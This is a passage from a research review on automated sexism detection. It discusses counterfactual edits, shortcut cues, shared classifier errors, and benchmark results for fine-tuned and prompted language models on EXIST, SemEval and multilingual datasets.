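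The labellers agreed more on the content of the edits (Randolph's kappa of 0.86) than of the original messages (0.62), so most of the edits were clearly harmless to human readers. Nobody edited harmless messages to make them sexist, so the edits test only whether a detector raises false alarms, not whether it misses sexism.

The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on the older tweets. This kind of classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. It scored about 90% F1 on unedited test messages, but below 70% when edited messages replaced all the non-sexist ones.

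The detector's word weights show some of the shortcuts it had learned. "Rt", which marks a retweet, was the third strongest sign of sexism, almost level with "girl". "Kat" was the third strongest sign that a tweet was not sexist. Samory and colleagues identify Kat as a female television host whom many of the tweets attack viciously, but not over her sex. Her name did indicate a non-sexist tweet in this collection, but it would be useless or misleading anywhere else.

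The researchers then retrained their models with edits in place of half the non-sexist training messages. The models did as well as before, or better, on the edited test messages and detected between 1% and 10% more of the unedited sexist messages, depending on the dataset. "rt" and "kat" were no longer among the five strongest cues.

### How much of the recovery carries over

*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with RoBERTa-large, a more powerful model. It classified 92.7% of the original messages correctly but only 49.2% of the edited ones. Training with the human edits raised accuracy on the edited messages to 91.8%, but accuracy on a separate collection of statements about the workplace rose only from 81.0% to 83.1%.

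The model gained 43 percentage points on edits like those it had trained on and two points on other material. One reason may be that all the edits belong to the non-sexist class, so a model can learn to recognise the crowdworkers' typical wording instead of the absence of sexism.

Edit tests also need a control, because a detector may change its answer even when the meaning stays the same. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that harmless paraphrases of medical questions changed a language model's answers about as often as changes to the patient's gender did. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), Sen, Samory and colleagues ran such a control for sexism by replacing words in the test messages with synonyms. BERT's macro-F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.78, much less than it fell on edited messages, so sensitivity to wording explains only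 a small part of those larger drops.

### Questionnaire items as a harder test

The questionnaire items work like a ready-made edit test. The sexist and reverse-coded items are about the same subjects, so a detector has to judge what each item claims. When Samory and colleagues trained models on some of the items and tested them on the rest, the best F1 was 72%, compared with over 90% for the same kind of test on the older tweets.

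The best model trained on other data was BERT, which scored 63% after training on a mixture of sources that included edits, and 60% without the edits. The 63% may overstate how well the model would do on questionnaire items it had never seen, because the mixture combined all the sources, apparently including some of those items. Logistic regression trained on the older tweets with their original labels scored 42%, which is worse than guessing.

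The items are difficult partly because academics wrote them in neutral language that rarely occurs on Twitter. But this style can't explain why models trained on the items themselves reached only 72%.

Samory and colleagues also found that BERT made more mistakes on messages the crowdworkers had disagreed about, on the "benevolent" tweets and on endorsements of inequality. Training that included edited messages made it better at telling sexist insults from other insults.

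### Gender words as a side effect

In their 2021 study, Sen and colleagues found that 79% of the edits to sexist messages added or removed a gender word, while only 10% involved a negation such as "not", so the "as smart as men" example is not typical. One worker changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". The gender-word baseline classifies both versions correctly, so the edited messages are a weaker test of reliance on gender words than the "as smart as men" example suggests.

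Training with such edits also leads a model to treat gender words as signs of sexism. After this training, the logistic regression classifier gave more weight to "girl" and "man", and "women" and "girls" joined its five strongest cues for sexism. Its strongest cues for a harmless message were now "people", "kid" and "person". Samory and colleagues see this as an improvement, because the cues are more general than a television host's name. But the classifier also became more likely to rate any message about women as sexist.

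In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on EXIST tweets that all contain gender words. The table shows the results for BERT, with message counts calculated from the published rates.

| Training data | Harmless tweets flagged (of 1,046) | Sexist tweets missed (of 1,178) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages only | 16%, or about 167 | 64%, or about 754 | 0.57 |
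| Original messages and edits | 37%, or about 387 | 33%, or about 389 | 0.65 |

With edits, the detector made fewer mistakes overall but more than twice as many false alarms. Much of the change looks like the effect of a lower threshold for labeling a tweet sexist. If the detector's scores for sexist and harmless tweets follow two bell curves of equal width, these error rates imply an AUC of about 0.67 without edits and 0.71 with them, only a slight improvement in ranking sexist tweets above harmless ones.

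On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate speech detectors, the ranking did not improve. After training with edits, BERT flagged 17 percentage points more of the harmless sentences about women and 16 points more of the hateful ones.

On an ordinary platform, most messages about women are harmless, so training a detector with edits would add far more false alarms than correct detections. If 5% of 1,000 such messages were sexist, the detector trained with edits would find about 15 more of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 200 more messages that were not sexist, including some from women describing their own experiences.

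### Edits written by language models

Human edits are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to automate them. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared edits of the same sexist messages by three programs: ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, which was built to produce variations of a sentence. The researchers checked 100 edits from each program by hand and found that 57% of the 300 were still sexist. ChatGPT failed in 14% of cases, so the other two together failed in nearly 80%.

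In one edit, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women". The new sentence reverses the stereotype but is still a sweeping comparison of the sexes. A detector trained on many such edits would learn to classify some stereotypes as harmless.

ChatGPT's edits were not minimal. It changed an average of 11.6 words per message, compared with 2.4 for people. For example, it rewrote "I do not like female engineering teachers" to say that the writer had no preference for female or male ones. When a rewrite is longer and more formal than its original, a detector can use length or tone to tell them apart.

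The machine edits still helped in training. On sexism collections that the detectors had not seen, RoBERTa did best when its training data included both human and machine edits. It also beat the Perspective API's toxicity score, but Sen and colleagues used the service's recommended threshold of 0.7 without adjusting it, which may explain part of the gap.

Newer models write better edits. In Bae and colleagues' 2025 experiments, RoBERTa-large trained with edits by GPT-4o-mini reached 88.5% accuracy on the human-edited test messages, only about three points lower than when trained with human edits. The experiments also used a new training method, so the edits alone may not fully explain the result.

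*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses edits during classification, not only during training. For a task about people's occupations, Claude Opus rewrites a text to change or remove every sign of the person's gender. This works because gender is irrelevant to the task. The same edit would often remove the sexism from a sexist message, so a sexism detector would need edits that change something else, such as the topic or politeness.

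### Mistakes that ten detectors shared

Edits test for shortcuts that researchers already suspect, while reading a detector's mistakes can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test. Kirk and colleagues looked at the ten best systems in the SemEval-2023 competition. All ten misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test comments: they missed 100 sexist comments and wrongly flagged 62 others as sexist. The table shows how many of the missed comments, and how many test comments overall, fall into each of the competition's four categories.

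| Category | Sexist test comments | Missed by all ten systems | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 89 | 9 | 10% |
| Derogation | 454 | 34 | 7% |
| Animosity | 333 | 41 | 12% |
| Prejudiced discussion | 94 | 16 | 17% |

Kirk and colleagues point out that detectors missed more comments in the animosity category, which covers subtle sexism, than in any other. But the detectors missed the largest share of comments in prejudiced discussion, the category for comments that deny or justify discrimination.

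Two of the researchers then read 100 of the 162 comments and judged that the systems were wrong about 76 of them and that the other 24 had the wrong label. Of these 24, 17 were sexist comments that the labellers had marked as harmless, often because the writer had phrased a stereotype as speculation, and seven were harmless comments labelled sexist. The systems had therefore been right in 17 of the sample's 41 apparent false alarms. The researchers considered nine of the 24 to be borderline cases that could get either label depending on the context.

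Of the 76 real mistakes, 52 were missed comments and 24 were false alarms. Kirk and colleagues describe the recurring types but don't count them. The table below lists the main types of missed comment. Its last two columns are inferences from how the scores work, not test results.

| Type | Example | Would a stereotype score catch it? | Would a toxicity score catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backhanded compliment | "STEM ain't hard, wamans can do it too!" | Possibly | Unlikely |
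| Stereotype inside a joke | A smart car won't turn on with the wife in the driving seat | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Slang and rare insults | "hag", "witch" | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Irony | "either you worship women or you're a misogynist" | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Violence phrased as a question | Someone asks how to learn to choke a woman | Unlikely | Likely |

The two entries for stereotype scores are "possibly" because the result depends on how the score is built. The compliment implies that women are bad at science and the joke implies that they are stupid, but neither stereotype is stated. Liu's models learned from sentences that mostly state the stereotype outright, so they could easily give both comments a low score. A language model that first writes down the implied belief and then rates it would be more likely to detect the stereotypes.

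Neither score can detect irony, because irony depends on what the writer means. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study of sexism in videos, gives "It is time to acknowledge that men hold social and legal privileges over women" as an example of sexist irony. The same sentence is a feminist argument when the speaker means it sincerely. The problem also occurs in Hausa, where detectors often misclassified sarcastic messages and requests for clarification, according to *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025).

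### False alarms

A low toxicity score can also help correct a detector's false alarms. Kirk and colleagues describe three groups of false alarms, one of which is neutral descriptions of movements associated with sexism, such as that of men who have sworn off women. These descriptions are civil, so their toxicity scores would probably be low.

Another group consists of complaints about one woman's behaviour. Their tone would tend to raise a toxicity score. One ends with "Women can be dumb", which might also raise a stereotype score. Many readers would call that comment sexist, so some of the 76 mistakes are open to dispute.

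The remaining group is counterspeech, in which people object to sexism. In one comment, the writer swears and complains that women always have to entertain men to avoid being attacked. The swearing would raise a toxicity score, and the general claim about women and men could raise a stereotype score, so both scores would probably be wrong in the same way as the detectors.

Later studies found the same weakness in other models. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT and RoBERTa, when trained on the comment collection CivilComments, treat mentions of racism or sexism as a cue in themselves. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (Dutta and Banducci, 2025) tested five small open language models on tweets about female members of the British Parliament and found that the models often labelled objections to sexism as sexist. The size of the problem is uncertain because, where three people had labelled a tweet,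 the researchers used the label with the fewest votes.

### How many mistakes involve stereotypes

Few of the sexist French tweets that Chiril and colleagues' detector missed contained a stereotype. *MuSeD* (2025), a study of Spanish-language videos, found implicit sexism, such as stereotypes, in about nine (20%) of the 44 videos that models kept misclassifying. Human labellers agreed less on those videos than on the rest of the collection.

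## Large language models as detectors of sexism

Researchers use toxicity and stereotype scores as stand-ins because a purpose-built sexism detector needs thousands of labelled messages. A large language model removes much of that need. A researcher can give it a definition of sexism and a message, and ask for a yes or a no. The remaining difficulties are choosing the definition and getting the model to apply it well.

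Researchers can improve on the plain prompt by adding a few labelled examples (few-shot prompting) or by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on labelled messages. They can also collect several answers, from different models or from one model in different roles, and choose the label by a vote or a debate.

### The value of a definition

*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) compared five prompts on English and Spanish tweets from the EXIST competitions. The table gives the macro-F1 for each prompt, averaged over eight OpenAI models.

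| Prompt | Mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One-line instruction to classify the post | 0.661 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 0.675 |
| Role of a trained EXIST labeller | 0.722 |
| EXIST's five categories of sexism | 0.728 |
| The five categories as a checklist | 0.731 |

The one-line instruction leaves each model to apply whatever notion of sexism it learned in training. Scores from this instruction varied almost three times as much as scores from the prompt with the categories (a standard deviation of 0.080 against 0.028). Stereotyping is one of the five categories, so it is now one part of the measure instead of all of it.

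A prompt can also expose faults in a definition that human labellers might correct without comment. *MEMEWEAVER* (2026), a study of sexist memes, uses a prompt taken from the EXIST guidelines. The guidelines count criticism of sexism as sexist, but the prompt also defines a meme as non-sexist if it does not prejudice, underestimate or discriminate against women. A meme that mocks a sexist boss therefore fits both definitions.

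Fine-tuning improved GPT-4o more than choosing among the better prompts did. With the checklist, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.724 on 692 test tweets. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.800 by training the model on 554 tweets and to about 0.82 by training it on 5,536. A version trained only on the 665 tweets that had split the six labellers three to three scored 0.653. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o, so these figures are a better guide to the relative value of prompts and training than to what current models can do.

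### The tweets of EXIST 2025

For EXIST 2025, teams submitted 158 sets of labels marking whether each of 2,076 test tweets was sexist. Plaza and colleagues report F1 for the sexist class, on which a program that called every tweet sexist would score 0.570. The best entry scored 0.817. It used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The runner-up scored 0.800. It used a language model to write justifications, which helped fine-tune a smaller model that classified the tweets.

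Large models did much worse without training on the task. In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) gave GPT-5.2 a simple prompt and the same test tweets. It scored 0.704, and would have ranked about 119th on the competition's official measure. The best of the other models without task training scored 0.714. A prompt with a fuller definition might have helped GPT-5.2, as it helped the older models that Wang and colleagues tested. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2.

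### A debate among expert roles

Alajmi and Pergola's own system uses a large model only for difficult messages. A fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B first labels each message and gives a probability for its label. If the probability is high enough, the label stands. Otherwise the message goes through four further steps:

1. A larger model writes an opinion in each of six roles: a linguist, a psychologist, a gender studies expert, a legal expert, a victim of sexism and an ordinary person.
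2. It receives all six opinions and, in each role, has to respond to at least one of the others. It can change its label.
3. Another prompt produces a summary of the debate.
4. A separate model, acting as the judge, gets the message, the opinions and the summary, and gives the final label.

The table shows how much each part contributed. The two columns use different measures, F1 for the sexist class and macro-F1, so figures can only be compared within a column.

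| System | EXIST 2025 tweets (F1) | SemEval-2023 comments (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt | 0.704 | 0.731 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.760 | 0.782 |
| The same model, improved training | 0.809 | 0.899 |
| Improved training and debate | 0.823 | 0.921 |
| Best competition entry | 0.817 | 0.875 |

The improved training used several datasets, gave more weight to rare and difficult examples, and adjusted the threshold. On both collections, it accounts for about four fifths of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning, and the debate accounts for the rest.

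On the tweets, the full system leads the best competition entry by only 0.007, which could be sampling error. Wang and colleagues' scores on 692 tweets had a margin of error of about ±0.03, which implies a margin of nearly ±0.02 on 2,076 tweets. The lead on the SemEval comments is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

A system can send difficult messages to a debate or a human moderator only if it can identify them. Wang and colleagues had a fine-tuned GPT-4o label only the half of the tweets with the highest reliability scores. Accuracy was 87.9% when the score was the model's confidence alone, and 96.2% when it also included how much the six human labellers agreed. But a platform doesn't have six human labels for a new tweet. When agreement was predicted from the text instead, accuracy was 88.7%, only slightly better than with confidence alone.

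### Hostile and mild wording

A model given a definition of sexism may still be swayed by a message's tone. In *BeyondGender*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) labelled about 21,000 English and Chinese comments for sexism, then labelled the sexist ones for target, tone, misogyny and misandry (hatred of, contempt for or prejudice against men). Their definition of sexism is narrower than most because it excludes descriptions of inequality that show no prejudice by the writer, and gendered insults provoked by unrelated misconduct.

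The two main results are an F1 of 0.87 for misogyny in English, from GPT-3.5, and 0.62 for misandry in Chinese, from a BERT model trained on the comments. The English result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the sexist English comments are misogynistic. Alpaca, an early open model, scored 0.85 by labelling all the sexist comments misogynistic. Detecting sexism in general has a similar problem. About 76% of the English test comments are sexist, so labelling every comment sexist would give an F1 of 0.86, and no model scored higher.

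The lower Chinese score is probably the better result. About 35% of the sexist Chinese comments in the dataset are misandrist. If the test set has a similar share, labeling every sexist comment misandrist would score only about 0.52.

BERT's mistakes on the Chinese comments depended on tone. It labelled 57% of the hostile comments without misandry as misandrist, but only 42% of the mild comments with it, as one would expect from a toxicity score. GPT-3.5 also missed more Chinese misogyny when the wording was mild (20%) than when it was hostile (7%).

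GPT-3.5 and Alpaca are several generations old, and the mild label covers both benevolent and neutral wording. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well current models detect benevolent sexism.

### Benevolent sexism and quoted stereotypes

The debate system did surprisingly well on backhanded compliments, which are sexist but sound kind. Its F1 on this SemEval-2023 subcategory was 0.97, up from 0.23 without the debate. On the subcategory for stereotypes and supposedly immutable differences, F1 rose from 0.56 to about 0.73.

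But the test contained only 18 backhanded compliments, and an F1 of 0.97 means the system found all of them with one false alarm. When the better version of the system had to choose among the four broad categories instead, its F1 on animosity, which includes both subcategories, fell from 0.56 to 0.52. It is hard to see why a system that recognises the subcategories so well would do worse on the broad category, so the result needs repeating on more comments.

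The most informative test of a 2026 model uses 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, which Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected for *What Majority Labels Hide*. Three native speakers of its dialect labelled each comment, using a definition of sexism that covers benevolent sexism and denials of discrimination. Bazaid and Zubiaga chose videos by topic, such as marriage or inheritance, so sexist and harmless comments come from the same discussions. This avoids the main weakness of the Call Me Sexist dataset, where most harmless messages are about unrelated topics.

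GPT-5.6 Terra, given the labellers' definition and 24 examples, scored a macro-F1 of 0.799 on the 1,347 test comments. AraBERT, an Arabic BERT model trained on the other comments, scored 0.771. This small lead was no longer statistically clear when the researchers combined each model's repeated runs into one decision per comment.

Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 errors by type, including 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught and both trained Arabic models missed. Twenty of the 73 prescribed gender roles or were benevolent, and another 21 made a generalisation inside a longer story. Among the sorted errors, GPT-5.6 Terra missed no prescriptive or benevolent comments. This is good evidence that a recent model given a definition of sexism detects polite sexism better than a smaller model trained on a few thousand examples.

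False alarms made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors. The researchers examined 89 harmless comments that it flagged but neither trained model did. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice and 22 were neutral debate about roles, money or law. In one, the writer tells another woman that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women, not a choice. All three Egyptian labellers marked the comment as not sexist, but it resembles a prescriptive stereotype, so it might well get a high stereotype score too.

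A definition of sexism can't settle disputed cases, because people who share a definition still apply it differently. The three labellers were unanimous on only 66% of the comments. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled as sexist more than half of the comments that only one of them had called sexist. It was also poor at predicting which comments people would disagree about, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.62, about the same as a simple model based on word counts. A platform therefore could not rely on it to pick out the comments that need a human decision.

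Models still have difficulty telling a quoted or criticised stereotype from an endorsed one. GPT-5.6 Terra alone wrongly flagged as sexist five of the Arabic comments that object to sexism, the trained models alone flagged seven, and all of them flagged two more. These counts don't give error rates because the researchers sorted only misclassified comments. A single person did the sorting.

EXIST 2025 tested the distinction more directly. In one task, teams had to identify the tweets that were not sexist and predict the author's intention in the rest. The best macro-F1 was 0.569, compared with 0.160 for labelling every tweet not sexist. The debate among expert roles may make the problem worse. It lowered F1 from 0.41 to at most 0.19 on comments supporting the mistreatment of individual women, where labellers had to separate victim-blaming from neutral statements about risk. On comments supporting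 systemic discrimination, as opposed to good-faith debate about women's rights, F1 fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

*Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* gives two examples from a language with far less training text than English. GPT-5 correctly flagged a Hausa saying that sounds like a compliment but treats women as ornaments. It also flagged a question about whether a woman is better off at home, which the human labellers had marked as harmless because the writer was only asking.

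With five examples in the prompt, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.86 on the Hausa texts, slightly above the 0.84 of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model trained on the data. With ten examples, GPT-5's F1 fell to 0.73. More examples should not hurt this much, so the result probably depends heavily on which examples the researchers chose. The sexist texts came from a survey of 66 native speakers and from translated SemEval comments, while some of the harmless ones came from another Hausa collection, so differences in topic may have helped the models. Only about 13% of the participants in the survey's main round were women.

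OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Terra with the GPT-6 series. Nobody seems to have published a test of the strongest public models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on benevolent sexism or quoted stereotypes.

### Memes, videos and sensor data

EXIST 2026 replaced tweets with memes and TikTok videos, so the competition's latest results on plain text are from 2025. Teams classified 8,294 memes and videos in 2026, and 122 teams submitted 1,306 sets of predictions. Of these, 351 were for deciding whether a meme is sexist, the most of any task.

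The organisers also recorded how people reacted to the memes and videos. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, a smartwatch that measured their heart rate and a headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and covered 100 to 170 items. Teams could use the recordings to train their systems.

Such data might show which part of a meme holds viewers' attention, or reveal a reaction they didn't report. But a platform has no recordings for a new post, so a detector in use would have to work without them. A meme that condemns sexism may also upset viewers as much as one that expresses it.

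### Stereotypes as an explanation

Stereotypes could still explain why a message is sexist, even if stereotype scores are no longer needed for detection. Labadie-Tamayo, Böck and colleagues (2025), in *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark*, built a detector that makes such explanations possible. They had a language model suggest adjectives to distinguish kinds of tweets, which produced a list of 132, including "stereotypical", "paternalistic" and "vitriolic". They then asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each adjective describes each tweet. An adjective's score for a tweet is the probability that the answer begins with some form of "yes".

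Each tweet becomes a list of 132 numbers. For example, "Women can't drive" might get 0.9 for "stereotypical" and 0.1 for "vitriolic" (invented values). A small classifier learns from labelled tweets to turn these numbers into a label. The ten adjectives that score highest after the classifier adjusts their weights serve as the explanation for the label.

On its own, this detector had an F1 of 0.739 on the EXIST 2025 tweets and came 105th. Combined with XLM-RoBERTa, it scored 0.777, slightly below the 0.784 of XLM-RoBERTa alone, which had more training data. The adjectives were more useful for judging a writer's intention, where the combined model had a macro-F1 of 0.518 and XLM-RoBERTa alone had 0.489. The explanation therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when the detector is combined with another model.

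Some of the explanations make sense. For a tweet whose writer finds it "difficult to watch women's boxing", the ten adjectives include "traditionalist", "generalizing" and "stereotypical". Other explanations don't fit the tweet. One Spanish tweet says that women should be obedient, a plain prescriptive stereotype, but its adjectives include "predatory" and "rape-advocating" and not "stereotypical", "traditionalist" or "paternalistic". Another Spanish tweet only reports a large gender gap in the writer's province, but its adjectives include "victim-blaming" and "prejudiced". These adjectives seem to describe the tweet's subject, or the attitudes it brings to mind, rather than the writer's beliefs.

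Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also list the leading adjectives for each of EXIST's five categories of sexism. "Belligerent" and "intolerant" appear in all five lists and "paternalistic" in four. "Stereotypical" appears only in the English list for the "stereotyping and dominance" category, where it ranks last. The lists rank adjectives by their average value among correctly classified tweets, so an adjective can rank high without helping to distinguish one category from another.

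The 132 adjectives also include "sexist" and "misogynistic", so the detector partly relies on asking Llama outright whether a tweet is sexist. A stricter test would remove such words, retrain the classifier, and then set the scores for "stereotypical" and "stereotyping" to zero. If few labels changed, those two adjectives would describe the tweets but not explain the detector's decisions.
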